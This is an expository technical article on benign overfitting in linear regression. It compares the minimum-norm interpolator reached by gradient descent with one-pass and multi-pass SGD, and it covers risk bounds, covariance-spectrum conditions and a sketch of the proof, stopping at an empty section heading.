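# Benign overfitting of stochastic gradient descent in linear models: how SGD's noise changes the picture from full-batch gradient descent

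## Linear regression with more parameters than data, and two ways to train it

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data more closely than the noise level, often exactly, and still predicts new data almost as well as the best model of its kind. In experiments, deep neural networks that fit an image-classification training set perfectly still predicted reasonably well, even after many of the labels had been corrupted, although statistics textbooks had long presented an exact fit to noisy data as the standard example of harmful overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studied this phenomenon in perhaps the simplest model where it can arise, linear prediction with squared error and more adjustable weights than training examples. Such a model has infinitely many exact fits, and the training algorithm determines which one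 it learns.

The best-understood algorithm is full-batch gradient descent (GD), which computes the error gradient over the whole training set before each change to the weights. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient from one or a few examples at a time. Each step takes little compute but is noisy, and researchers disagree about how the noise affects benign overfitting. Some hold that a single pass of SGD over the data regularises itself, meaning it limits overfitting without a penalty term. Others hold that the noise only adds error, or that it leads training to a different solution. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different versions of SGD on different kinds of data.

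### The model and its excess risk

An input x is a vector of d numbers and its label y is a single number, with

y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + ε.

Here w* is the best linear predictor, ⟨w*, x⟩ is its inner product with the input, and ε is the label noise, which has mean zero and variance σ² for every input. The training set consists of n independent pairs. X is the n-by-d matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and Y is the vector of their labels. The dimension d exceeds n and may be infinite.

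The expected squared error of a weight vector w on a new pair is σ² plus a term that depends on w. No predictor can remove σ², so the quantity of interest is the remainder, the excess risk:

excess risk of w = (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) = Σ_i λ_i ⟨v_i, w − w*⟩².

The matrix H = E[xxᵀ] is the covariance of the inputs (strictly, their second-moment matrix), the v_i are its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ ... form the covariance spectrum. Excess risk is thus a squared distance from w to w* in which each direction counts in proportion to its eigenvalue. A weight error of size 1 adds 1 to the excess risk along a direction with eigenvalue 1, but only a millionth along a direction with eigenvalue 10⁻⁶. Benign overfitting depends on this difference. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition, whereas *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD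 for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a factor of 1/2, which changes the numbers but none of the comparisons.

Two infinite spectra recur in the literature. The power law λ_i = i^(-2) decays quickly, while λ_i = i^(-1)log^(-2)(i + 1) decays barely fast enough for its sum to be finite. A third standard case is finite-dimensional, with a few large eigenvalues followed by many small, equal ones.

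### The updates

GD starts at w_0 = 0 and repeats

w_{t+1} = w_t − (γ/n) Σ_i x_i(⟨x_i, w_t⟩ − y_i),

where γ is the stepsize and the bracket is the current prediction error on example i. SGD keeps one term of the average:

w_{t+1} = w_t − γ x_j(⟨x_j, w_t⟩ − y_j).

The versions of SGD differ only in how they choose j.

One-pass SGD uses examples j = 1, 2, ..., n once each, in order, so it is limited to n steps. Because no example influences the weights before its turn, the expected update is −γH(w_t − w*), a gradient step on the true risk rather than the training error. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, keep γ constant and output the average of the successive weight vectors, or iterates. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues halve the stepsize at regular intervals and output the last iterate.

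With-replacement SGD draws j uniformly at random from the n training examples at every step and can run indefinitely. Its expected update equals GD's update on the same training set. Multi-epoch SGD shuffles the training set, goes through it once, reshuffles and starts again. Wu, Braverman and colleagues (2020) study this variant with small batches in *Direction Matters*. It can't reuse an example within an epoch, so its expected update given the earlier draws is no longer a GD step. Despite the similar name, what Zou and colleagues call "multi-pass SGD" in their 2022 paper is with-replacement SGD.

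### Why GD and SGD share an endpoint

An interpolator is a weight vector w that fits every training label exactly, so that Xw = Y. When d > n and the inputs have a continuous distribution, an interpolator exists almost surely, and the set of all interpolators has dimension d − n. GD and with-replacement SGD converge to the same interpolator when both start at zero.

Every update above adds a combination of training inputs to the weights. After any number of steps, then, w_t = Xᵀa for some vector a of n coefficients. If such a vector interpolates, a must solve XXᵀa = Y. The n-by-n matrix XXᵀ is invertible, so there is exactly one solution, and it gives

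ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y.

Any other interpolator equals ŵ + u with Xu = 0. Such a u is orthogonal to every training input and hence to ŵ, so ‖ŵ + u‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖u‖². Therefore ŵ is the minimum-norm interpolator. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives much the same argument. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) adds that the limit depends on the starting point but not on stepsize, momentum or batch size. From a nonzero start, the limit is the interpolator nearest to it.

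The argument so far shows where the iterates end if they converge to an interpolator. That they do converge follows from expanding the squared distance to ŵ after one SGD step. Write e for y_j − ⟨x_j, w_t⟩, the error on the chosen example. Because ŵ fits y_j exactly, e also equals ⟨x_j, ŵ − w_t⟩, and

‖w_{t+1} − ŵ‖² = ‖w_t − ŵ‖² − γ(2 − γ‖x_j‖²)e².

*Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (Azizan and Hassibi, 2018) derives convergence from an identity of this kind. If γ is below 2/max‖x_i‖², the distance never grows and the squared errors have a finite sum, so the errors converge to zero. For SGD that samples with replacement, the identity also gives a rate. Averaged over the random draw, e² equals ‖X(w_t − ŵ)‖²/n, which is at least μ‖w_t − ŵ‖²/n, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. If γ = 1/R², where R² = max‖x_i‖², each step therefore multiplies the expected squared distance by at most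 1 − μ/(nR²). *The Power of Interpolation* (2017) established this kind of exponential convergence for a wider class of losses.

SGD converges here without shrinking its steps because every prediction error is zero at ŵ, so every per-example gradient is zero too, not just their average. *Accelerating SGD with momentum for over-parameterized learning* (2018) calls this effect automatic variance reduction and bounds the variance of the one-example gradient by a multiple of the squared distance to the interpolator. When no interpolator exists, as is usual when n exceeds d and the labels are noisy, some example always has a nonzero gradient. Azizan and Hassibi point out that SGD with a fixed stepsize then cannot converge.

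Until recently, such finite-time guarantees mostly concerned the average over many runs. *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime* (Galli, Parletta and Paudice, 2026) proves one for a single run, with any constant stepsize below 2/L, where L bounds the curvature of every per-example loss. For linear regression with half the squared error as loss, L can be max‖x_i‖². With stepsize 1/L and a start at zero, the average of the first t iterates has training loss at most (1 + (4/3)log(1/δ))·L‖ŵ‖²/t with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound does not involve μ, so a tiny μ does not weaken it.

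Although both methods converge to ŵ, they generally have different excess risk after the same number of steps, and with some stepsizes they approach ŵ from different directions.

### When the minimum-norm interpolator predicts well

GD and with-replacement SGD both end at ŵ, so the risk of ŵ determines whether either of them overfits benignly in the long run. Substituting the model into the formula for ŵ splits its error into two parts. The bias is the error that would remain without label noise. It arises because the training inputs span only n directions, and ŵ misses the part of w* outside that span. The variance is the error that comes from fitting the noise.

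Bartlett and colleagues determined the variance up to constant factors. They assume that the inputs, once rescaled to unit variance in every eigendirection, have independent coordinates with light (sub-Gaussian) tails. For each k, compare the sum of the eigenvalues after the k-th with the largest of them:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1}.

Let k* be the first k at which r_k reaches bn, where b is a constant. The first k* directions are the head and the rest are the tail. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the variance is about

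σ² ( k*/n + n·Σ_{i>k*} λ_i² / (Σ_{i>k*} λ_i)² ).

The upper bound has a matching lower bound of the same form. If k* is not small compared with n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant multiple of σ². The formula can also be written as σ²D/n, where the effective dimension D is the number of head directions, k*, plus a weighted contribution from the tail. The variance of one-pass SGD has the same form but a different cut-off between head and tail.

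Split each training input into a head part and a tail part, and write S for the sum of the tail eigenvalues. The second term comes from fitting the noise with the tail parts. When r_k is large compared with n, the tail parts spread over so many comparable directions that they are nearly orthogonal to one another, and each has squared length close to S. Adding ε_i/S times the tail part of x_i to the weights therefore fits the noise value ε_i, because it changes the prediction on x_i by about ε_i and barely changes the predictions on the other training examples. On a new input, this causes an error with mean square σ²·Σ_{i>k*} λ_i²/S². The n examples together give n times that, which is the second term. The head behaves like ordinary least squares with k* weights, whose variance is σ²k*/n.

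If the tail has p equal eigenvalues, the second term is σ²n/p. For example, with n = 1,000, ten large eigenvalues and a tail of 100,000 eigenvalues of 10⁻⁵ each, the variance is about 0.02σ², up to constants, even though ŵ fits every noisy label exactly.

The tail has a second effect, on the bias. In the head, ŵ acts like ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared norm of the weights) with a penalty of about S/n. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues collect the sharp bounds, which are due to Tsigler and Bartlett. Up to constants, the bias is

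(S/n)²·Σ_{i≤k*} ⟨v_i, w*⟩²/λ_i + Σ_{i>k*} λ_i⟨v_i, w*⟩².

So the tail must have many directions, to spread the noise, and little total variance compared with n, or it shrinks the signal.

Working out r_k for the standard spectra shows which of them meet the variance condition.

| Spectrum | r_k | Cut-off k* | Variance of ŵ, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(-i) | about 1.6 for every k | none | at least of order σ² |
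| i^(-2) | about k | about bn | at least of order σ² |
| i^(-1)log^(-2)(i) | about k·log k | about bn/log n | σ²/log n |
| k₀ large eigenvalues, then p equal small ones | p at k = k₀ | k₀, if p is at least bn | σ²(k₀/n + n/p) |

The power law i^(-2) fails because its eigenvalues decay too fast. Beyond any index k, the remaining eigenvalues add up to about 1/k and the largest of them is about 1/k², so only about k of the remaining directions matter. The head then grows in proportion to n, and k*/n never goes to zero. For the spectrum i^(-1)log^(-2)(i), the tail sum is about 1/log k and the largest eigenvalue in the tail is about 1/(k·log²k). Their ratio is about k·log k, and the extra factor of log k is just enough to make k*/n go to zero. It does so slowly, at a rate of about 1/log n, which is still about 0.07 at a million examples.

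Bartlett and colleagues show that when the eigenvalues are i^(-α)log^(-β)(i), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. They take this to suggest that benign overfitting is unusual for a fixed infinite-dimensional distribution. They consider it generic when the dimension is finite but grows faster than n, where the eigenvalues can decay arbitrarily slowly.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, treat a small head and a tail of p coordinates with equal variance τ. For the Euclidean norm, the condition on the tail is pτ ≪ n ≪ p, up to logarithms, which matches what Bartlett and colleagues had shown to be necessary and sufficient. Here pτ ≪ n keeps the shrinkage small, and n ≪ p keeps the fitted noise harmless. Other norms matter because some optimisers, such as Adam, can lead to interpolators that minimise them instead. For the ℓ1 norm,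 the sum of absolute weights, overfitting may not be benign. For inputs that take only the values plus and minus a constant, and a dimension exponential in n, Barzilai and Shamir construct noise for which the excess risk is at least σ²·log(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, although Gaussian inputs with the same covariance give benign overfitting.

The spectrum also determines how long SGD takes to reach ŵ. When the tail is long and flat, the smallest eigenvalue μ of XXᵀ is about S, and R² is roughly the sum of all eigenvalues. By the contraction rate above, n steps of with-replacement SGD multiply the expected squared distance to ŵ by at most about exp(−S/Σλ_i). If a flat tail holds half of the total variance, this factor is about 0.6, so SGD nearly interpolates after a few dozen passes' worth of steps. For the spectrum i^(-2), where interpolation is harmful, μ is only of order 1/n, so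 SGD needs on the order of n passes to converge in the slowest direction.

### Label noise, sampling noise and a single pass

Label noise is in the data, and GD fits it as readily as SGD does. The variance formula above gives the resulting error. Sampling noise comes from the algorithm and is the difference between a one-example gradient and the gradient it estimates, so GD has none. Either kind of noise can occur without the other. With noiseless labels, SGD still has sampling noise until it reaches an interpolator, and the one-pass bound of Zou and colleagues (2021) contains a separate term for it. When the labels are noisy, with-replacement SGD has no sampling noise once it reaches ŵ, even though ŵ fits the label noise completely.

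In one-pass SGD, label noise and sampling noise are harder to separate. Each step estimates the gradient H(w − w*), which is zero at w*, but the gradient from a single example at w* is −εx, which is nonzero unless the label is noiseless. Label noise therefore enters every step as sampling noise with covariance σ²H, and a run that starts at w* drifts away from it.

One pass of SGD also does not have to interpolate. A step on example t multiplies the error on that example by 1 − γ‖x_t‖², which is zero only for one particular stepsize, and later steps then disturb the fit. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives an extreme example with noiseless labels. In its simplest case, SGD takes one step from zero on a single training input, which has one informative coordinate of variance a and d uninformative coordinates of variance 1. For a = 100 and d = 1,000, the paper's formulas give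 a test error of 0.83 at the stepsize that fits the example exactly, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. The best stepsize is ten times larger and reduces the test error to 0.09, while the squared error on the training example rises to 81. That stepsize is five times the limit above which repeated steps on the same example diverge, so only a method that never returns to an example can use it.

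For one-pass SGD, benign overfitting therefore has to be defined without requiring an exact fit, as a training error below the noise level σ² together with an excess risk that goes to zero as n grows. Zou and colleagues (2021) tested which spectra produce it, in simulations with d = 2,000, σ² = 1 and averaged iterates. With eigenvalues λ_i = i^(-1), one pass overfitted and predicted badly. With i^(-1)log^(-2)(i), the training error fell well below σ² and the predictions were good, so the overfitting was benign. With i^(-2), where the minimum-norm interpolator fails, one pass also predicted well, but without overfitting, because the weights tended to lose their fit to the training examples.

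## The view that one pass of SGD regularises itself

When the covariance spectrum is i^(-2), the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ, which is the limit of GD, keeps an excess risk of order σ² however many examples it has, while one pass of SGD predicts well with no penalty term. Zou and colleagues made the strongest case that SGD regularises itself. In 2021 they proved an upper bound on the excess risk of one-pass SGD for any covariance spectrum with a finite sum, and a lower bound with the same terms. Both bounds are for a constant stepsize γ and the average of the iterates w_0, ..., w_{n−1}. Zou and colleagues compare these bounds with the risk of ŵ.

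### What the bound assumes

The eigenvalues of H must have a finite sum, tr H. The inputs must also satisfy a condition on their fourth moments. For some constant α, and for every symmetric matrix A without negative eigenvalues,

E[xxᵀAxxᵀ] ⪯ α·tr(HA)·H,

where ⪯ means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalues. Setting A to the identity shows what this rules out. If one weights the inputs by their squared length, which averages tr H, their second moment in any direction may grow by at most a factor of α·tr H. Gaussian inputs satisfy the condition with α = 3. So do all inputs with light (sub-Gaussian) tails after rescaling, for a suitable α, and their coordinates need not be independent, as Bartlett and colleagues require for ŵ. The condition does exclude some simple cases. If x is the i-th coordinate vector with probability p_i, then α must be at least 1/p_i for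 every i, and no constant works in infinite dimension. Zou and colleagues conjecture that a weaker condition would cover this case.

The assumption on the noise requires only that E[ε²xxᵀ] ⪯ σ²H, so the noise may vary with the input and the true relation need not be linear.

Finally, γ must be below 1/(α·tr H), which is 1/(3·tr H) for Gaussian inputs. GD on the true risk would be stable at any stepsize below 2/λ_1. SGD needs a smaller one because a step on example x multiplies the error along x by 1 − γ‖x‖², and ‖x‖² is typically near tr H, which can be far larger than λ_1. *A Simplified Analysis of SGD for Linear Regression with Weight Averaging* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) recovers the same bounds for Gaussian inputs with more elementary algebra. Its stepsize limit for batches of b examples is 1/(λ_1 + (2/b)·tr H), which rises towards 1/λ_1 as the batch grows.

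### The bound, term by term

Write w*_i for ⟨v_i, w*⟩, the component of w* along the i-th eigenvector. The cut-off k* is the number of eigenvalues of at least 1/(γn). For a start at w_0 = 0, the bound is

excess risk ≤ 4B + 4(σ² + 2αU)/(1 − γα·tr H) · D/n,

with

B = Σ_{i≤k*} w*_i²/(γ²n²λ_i) + Σ_{i>k*} λ_i w*_i²,

D = k* + (γn)² Σ_{i>k*} λ_i²,

U = Σ_{i≤k*} w*_i²/(γn) + Σ_{i>k*} λ_i w*_i².

(The factors of 4 are twice those of Zou and colleagues, who halve the squared error.)

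B is the bias, which comes from the signal the run has not yet learned. Each expected update is a gradient step on the true risk, so it multiplies the error along v_i by 1 − γλ_i. Averaging the n iterates leaves a fraction (1 − (1 − γλ_i)^n)/(γnλ_i) of the initial error. In the head this fraction is about 1/(γnλ_i), which gives the first sum in B. In the tail it is close to 1, so one pass learns almost nothing there and the second sum is the variance of the tail signal. Zhao, Li and Gu (2026) point out in *Settling the Burn-in Gap* that this part of the error is exactly the excess risk of deterministic GD on the true risk with averaged iterates. Because every head eigenvalue is at least 1/(γn) and every tail eigenvalue is smaller, B never exceeds ‖w*‖²/(γn). If w* has finite length, the bias therefore falls at least as fast as 1/n.

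The σ²D/n term comes from label noise, which adds γε_t x_t to the weights at example t. In a head direction, later steps shrink this error, and after averaging, each such direction contributes about σ²/n to the risk, as in ordinary least squares. In a tail direction, the error hardly decays, but it starts small, and the direction contributes only about (γnλ_i)² times as much as a head direction, a factor less than 1.

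The term with U comes from sampling noise, which remains even when the labels are exact. Until w reaches w*, the prediction error ⟨x, w − w*⟩ affects the weights much as label noise does. Its average variance over the run is U up to constants, so U adds to σ² in the bound. U is at most w*ᵀHw*, the variance of the signal, and shrinks as SGD learns the head. The divisor 1 − γα·tr H accounts for the same effect from noise already in the weights, and it makes the bound blow up as γ approaches its limit.

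### How tight it is

The lower bound needs a linear model with independent Gaussian noise, at least 500 examples, and a converse of the fourth-moment condition, E[xxᵀAxxᵀ] − HAH ⪰ β·tr(HA)·H. It is then

excess risk ≥ B/50 + (σ²/25 + βU/500)·D/n.

A better analysis therefore cannot remove any term from the upper bound, but the constants are loose. At γ = 1/(2α·tr H), the two bounds differ by a factor of 200 in both the bias and label-noise terms, so they determine how the risk scales with n and the spectrum but only loosely constrain its value.

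Zhao and colleagues have since tightened part of this. Their lower bound holds for all n ≥ 2 if γ is at most 1/(2λ_1), and under the linear model it places the bias between B/4 and B. They also correct Zou and colleagues' value of β for Gaussian inputs in more than one dimension from 2 to 1, which halves one term but does not change any rates.

### Which spectra one pass can handle

For a fixed spectrum with a finite sum and a fixed γ, the bound goes to zero as n grows. Decreasing eigenvalues with a finite sum must satisfy kλ_k → 0. Since λ_{k*} is at least 1/(γn), the head term k*/n is at most γk*λ_{k*}, which vanishes as k* grows. The tail term is at most γ times the sum of the tail eigenvalues, so it also vanishes, as does the bias if the signal has finite variance. This is the most general form of the claim that one pass regularises itself. No comparable result holds for ŵ, which fails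 on the spectrum i^(-2).

The speed depends on the spectrum. Zou and colleagues work out four examples, all for w* of bounded length.

| Spectrum | Excess risk of averaged one-pass SGD | Variance of ŵ |
|---|---|---|
| n^r eigenvalues of n^(-r), then about n^q equal ones with sum 1 | n^(r−1) + n^(1−q) | σ²(n^(r−1) + n^(1−q)) |
| i^(-(1+r)), r > 0 | n^(-r/(1+r)) | at least of order σ² |
| i^(-1)log^(-2)(i + 1) | 1/log²n | σ²/log n |
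| e^(-i) | log n/n | at least of order σ² |

The table omits constant factors, and its first row assumes 0 < r < 1 and q > 1. Faster eigenvalue decay helps one pass, because fewer eigenvalues exceed 1/(γn), but it hurts ŵ. Both methods succeed on the third spectrum, though one pass still has a smaller head, with about n/log²n directions against n/log n for ŵ. At a million examples, the table's rates there are about 0.005 for one pass and 0.07 for ŵ.

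### Two cases with 10,000 examples

Take Gaussian inputs, n = 10,000 and γ = 1/(6·tr H), half the largest stepsize that the theorem allows.

For λ_i = i^(-2), the eigenvalues sum to π²/6, so γ ≈ 0.101 and γn ≈ 1,013. An eigenvalue belongs to the head if i² ≤ 1,013, which gives k* = 31. The squares of the remaining eigenvalues sum to about 1.07 × 10⁻⁵, and multiplying by nγ² ≈ 102.7 gives 0.0011. Adding k*/n = 0.0031 gives a variance factor D/n of about 0.0042.

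If H has 100 eigenvalues of 1/100 and about 10⁸ smaller, equal eigenvalues that sum to 1, then tr H = 2 and γ = 1/12. The threshold 1/(γn) is 0.0012, so the head consists of the 100 large eigenvalues. The tail adds only 7 × 10⁻⁷.

| Spectrum | Method | k* | Head term | Tail term | Variance factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i^(-2) | one-pass SGD | 31 | 0.0031 | 0.0011 | 0.0042 |
| i^(-2) | ŵ | of order n | of order 1 | – | of order 1 |
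| 100 large, 10⁸ tiny | one-pass SGD | 100 | 0.0100 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0100 |
| 100 large, 10⁸ tiny | ŵ | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

On the first spectrum the gap is too wide for loose constants to explain. Even with the upper bound's constant of 8 at this stepsize, label noise adds at most 0.034σ² to the excess risk of one pass. The excess risk of ŵ can be estimated more precisely than "of order σ²". *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) classifies power-law spectra as a case of tempered overfitting, in which the error from fitting noise neither vanishes nor grows without limit. According to the summary in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023), interpolation on the spectrum i^(-a) gives a test error of a times the noise level when noise dominates. For i^(-2) the test error is therefore 2σ², and the excess risk is σ².

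The difference comes from the coefficients each method uses to combine the training inputs. The interpolator ŵ equals Xᵀa with a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹Y, and on this spectrum the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is only of order 1/n, so fitting the noise exactly can require coefficients thousands of times larger than the noise. One-pass SGD uses each example only once, so the coefficient of example t stays at γ times a single prediction error, where γ is about 0.1 here.

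On the second spectrum the variances agree, but one pass has more bias. If the signal lies in the 100 large directions, the averaged iterates miss about 1.4% of its variance, against roughly 0.01% for ŵ. When the signal variance equals σ², this bias is about 0.014σ², which is larger than the estimator's variance of 0.01σ². Averaging only the later iterates removes most of the bias, because the early ones are poor.

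### What the simulations add

The simulations used Gaussian inputs, d = 2,000, σ² = 1 and w*_i = 1/i, and Zou and colleagues averaged the curves over 20 runs. One pass overfitted badly on one spectrum, overfitted benignly on another and barely fitted the noise on the third. The bound accounts for all three outcomes.

With λ_i = i^(-1), the head has γn directions, so k*/n = γ, and the tail adds nearly another γ. The variance factor therefore stays near 2γ as n grows, until γn becomes comparable to d. In infinite dimension the theorem does not apply, because the sum of these eigenvalues diverges.

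The spectrum i^(-1)log^(-2)(i) is the benign case, but one-pass SGD overfits only mildly with the stepsizes the theorem allows. The noise ε_t enters the weights once, as γε_t x_t, and affects only the n − t later iterates in the average. On example t itself, the averaged weights reproduce, in expectation, at most a fraction γ·tr H·(n − t)/n of ε_t. Averaged over all examples, this fraction is at most γ·tr H/2, which is below 1/6 for Gaussian inputs. The expected training error therefore cannot fall below (5/6)²σ², or about 0.69σ². A much smaller training error requires a stepsize that the theorem does not cover.

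This calculation ignores the decay of the noise in the head directions, which has a large effect for the spectrum i^(-2), where the head holds nearly all of tr H. For n = 10,000 and γ = 1/(6·tr H), the limit γ·tr H/2 is about 8%, but the average fraction is only about 0.4% when the decay is included, so the weights retain almost none of the noise. Zhao and colleagues describe this as SGD forgetting noisy labels. The case in which one pass most clearly beats ŵ is therefore not strictly benign overfitting, because one pass hardly overfits.

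Zou and colleagues also compared SGD directly with ordinary least squares and tuned ridge regression on six problems with d = 200, using the spectra i^(-1) and i^(-2) with three choices of w* each. They tuned SGD's stepsize for every problem. SGD clearly beat ordinary least squares on some problems and was comparable to ridge regression. The comparison somewhat favours SGD over ordinary least squares, which has nothing to tune.

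### A short run or a random one?

One-pass SGD uses random one-example gradients and stops after n steps, whereas ŵ is the result of unlimited training. When SGD has lower risk than ŵ, either the randomness or the stopping could be the reason, but the bound suggests that it is mostly the stopping. Randomness enters the bound only through U and the divisor 1 − γα·tr H, and both increase the bound on the risk. The cut-off between head and tail depends on γn, which limits how far the run can move, and a deterministic method has such a limit too.

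Wu and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for GD on the training set, stopped after t steps. Its cut-off is 1/(γt), up to a constant, and its variance is σ²D/n, with t replacing n in the formula for D. The bound holds for γ up to 1/(2·tr H) and t up to a constant multiple of n, provided that the head is a small enough fraction of n. On the spectrum i^(-2), 10,000 steps of GD with γ = 1/(6·tr H) have the same variance factor as one pass of SGD, about 0.0042 up to constants, but no sampling noise. The GD bound also has a signal term, which does not change the order of the risk on this spectrum if the signal variance is at most comparable to σ². Wu and colleagues also show that on spectra that decay fast and without large gaps, GD with a suitable stopping time is at most a constant factor worse than one-pass SGD. They construct problems with slowly decaying spectra where this fails and SGD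 does better.

The simulations cannot settle the question, because none of them includes GD stopped early. In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022) found that the noise has no regularising effect when SGD draws repeatedly from a fixed training set. In the high-dimensional limit they study, the risk of SGD is never below that of gradient flow (GD with infinitesimal steps) at the same training time. One-pass SGD is a different algorithm, but their result makes it harder to attribute regularisation to randomness itself.

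Randomness has an indirect role because it limits the stepsize. In the example with 100 large eigenvalues, λ_1 is 0.01 and tr H is 2, so GD on the true risk would be stable with a stepsize hundreds of times larger than the theorem allows for SGD. With n steps and γ below 1/(α·tr H), the cut-off for one-pass SGD cannot fall below α·tr H/n, which gives it a built-in stopping point that GD lacks.

The same limit hurts when the signal lies in the tail. Suppose the spectrum is i^(-2) and all the signal lies along the hundredth eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is 10⁻⁴. With n = 10,000 and γ = 1/(6·tr H), γnλ is about 0.1, and the averaged weights miss 90% of the signal variance. GD can continue on the same data for a million steps, which raises its variance factor to about 0.04 but leaves only about 1% of the signal variance unlearned, again up to constants.

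## How the one-pass risk bound is proved, and what averaging changes

The excess risk of a weight vector w depends on its error Δ = w − w* only through the matrix ΔΔᵀ. Zou and colleagues prove their bounds by tracking the expected value of this matrix over the SGD run, a method that earlier papers had developed for finite-dimensional problems. The same calculation gives the risk of other outputs, such as the average of the later iterates or the last iterate alone.

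### Two processes and one recursion

Let Δ_t be the error after t examples. One step of SGD gives

Δ_t = (I − γx_tx_tᵀ)Δ_{t−1} + γε_tx_t.

Because this equation is linear, Δ_t is the sum of the errors of two runs on the same inputs, called the bias and variance processes. The bias process starts at w_0 and has no label noise. The variance process starts at w*, so label noise is its only source of error. Let B_t and C_t be the expected values of ΔΔᵀ in the bias and variance processes. The excess risk of the full run is at most twice the sum of their excess risks, and it equals the sum when the label noise has mean zero for every input.

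Apart from label noise, one step turns an expected error matrix A into

E[(I − γxxᵀ)A(I − γxxᵀ)] = (I − γH)A(I − γH) + γ²(E[xxᵀAxxᵀ] − HAH).

The first term on the right comes from taking an exact gradient step on the true risk. The second term is sampling noise, equal to γ² times the covariance of (xxᵀ − H)Δ, which is the difference between a one-example gradient with a noiseless label and the true gradient. This term has no negative eigenvalues, so it never reduces the error. Zou and colleagues drop −HAH, which can only loosen the bound, and keep γ²E[xxᵀAxxᵀ]. Label noise adds at most γ²σ²H to C_t at every step and nothing to B_t.

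The fourth-moment condition, E[xxᵀAxxᵀ] ⪯ α·tr(HA)·H, now has a simple reading. The number tr(HA) is the expected excess risk of the current iterate, so sampling noise acts at most like additional label noise with a variance of α times the current excess risk. For Gaussian inputs the expectation is exactly 2HAH + tr(HA)H. Meterez and colleagues use this to reduce the matrix recursion to one number per direction. If m_i is the expected squared error along v_i, one step replaces it by

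(1 − 2γλ_i + 2γ²λ_i²)m_i + γ²λ_i(σ² + Σ_j λ_jm_j).

The last sum is the current excess risk. It is the only link between the directions, so a large error along one eigenvector adds noise along all the others.

### From label noise to the effective dimension

In the variance process, label noise adds γ²σ²λ_i to m_i at each step, and the gradient removes a fraction of about 2γλ_i. The two balance when m_i is about γσ²/2, whatever the eigenvalue. This is why the first, crude bound is a multiple of the identity:

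C_t ⪯ γσ²/(1 − γα·tr H) · I for every t.

The divisor comes from a geometric series. Label noise produces an excess risk of at most γσ²·tr H. This excess risk acts like further label noise with variance γα·tr H·σ², which produces more excess risk, and so on. The series converges only if γα·tr H is below 1, which gives the theorem's stepsize limit.

The crude bound ignores the fact that the variance process starts with no error. In a direction with a small eigenvalue, n steps are too few to reach the balance. Zou and colleagues therefore use the crude bound only inside the sampling-noise term and solve the recursion again, which gives

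C_t ⪯ γσ²/(1 − γα·tr H) · (I − (I − γH)^t).

To pass from single iterates to their average, they use the fact that an error Δ_t has the expected value (I − γH)^(k−t)Δ_t at a later step k. Summing over all pairs of iterates bounds the variance of the average by

2σ²/((1 − γα·tr H)n²) · Σ_t Σ_i (1 − (1 − γλ_i)^t)(1 − (1 − γλ_i)^(n−t)).

The first factor measures how much noise direction i has gathered by step t, and the second how much of it stays in the later iterates. Replacing both t and n − t by n gives the simpler bound

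2σ²/((1 − γα·tr H)n) · Σ_i (1 − (1 − γλ_i)^n)².

The quantity 1 − (1 − γλ_i)^n is at most 1 and at most γnλ_i, and these two bounds are equal when λ_i = 1/(γn). Each of the k* directions with λ_i ≥ 1/(γn) therefore contributes at most 1 to the sum, and every other direction contributes at most (γnλ_i)². The total is at most D = k* + (γn)²Σ_{i>k*} λ_i².

Both factors are needed. Replacing them with 1 would make the sum d and give the classical rate σ²d/n, which is useless when d exceeds n. With the crude bound on C_t, only the first factor becomes 1, and each tail direction contributes γnλ_i to the sum instead of (γnλ_i)². In the earlier example with 100 large eigenvalues and 10⁸ tiny ones, n = 10,000 and γ = 1/12, the crude bound would raise the tail term of D/n from 7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.083.

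### Why the signal needs a running sum

The same two rounds do not work for the bias process. C_t grows from zero, so its limit is a sensible bound on every C_t. B_t shrinks instead, and the only bound that holds at every step is its starting value, which ignores everything the run learns. The risk of the average, however, depends on the B_t mainly through their sum S_n = B_0 + ... + B_{n−1}:

bias ≤ 2/(γn²) · tr[(I − (I − γH)^n)S_n].

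This running sum grows and obeys the same recursion as C_t, with B_0 in place of the label noise. Zou and colleagues can therefore bound it crudely and then refine the bound.

For the crude bound, suppose γ is below 1/(α·tr H). Each step then reduces the expected squared distance to w* by at least γ times the current excess risk. This distance cannot become negative, so the excess risks of all iterates of the bias process add up to at most ‖w_0 − w*‖²/γ. The proof sharpens this by replacing ‖w_0 − w*‖² with a bound on how much n steps can reduce the squared distance. For w_0 = 0 that bound is 2Σ_i min(1, γnλ_i)w*_i², and dividing it by γn gives 2U, where U is the signal term in the theorem. Solving the recursion again splits the bound on S_n into two parts. The part from B_0 is the error of gradient descent on the true risk and gives the term B. The part from sampling noise has the same form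 as the label-noise bound and gives the term U·D/n.

Only this half of the proof uses the full fourth-moment condition. For the variance process, the case A = I is enough, which requires E[‖x‖²xxᵀ] ⪯ R²H for some constant R, because the crude bound on C_t is a multiple of I. S_n can be far larger in some directions than in others, so its sampling noise has to be measured by tr(HS_n). For the lower bound, Zou and colleagues use the same recursions with the converse condition, under which sampling noise is at least as large as label noise with a variance of β times the excess risk.

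### One head direction and one tail direction

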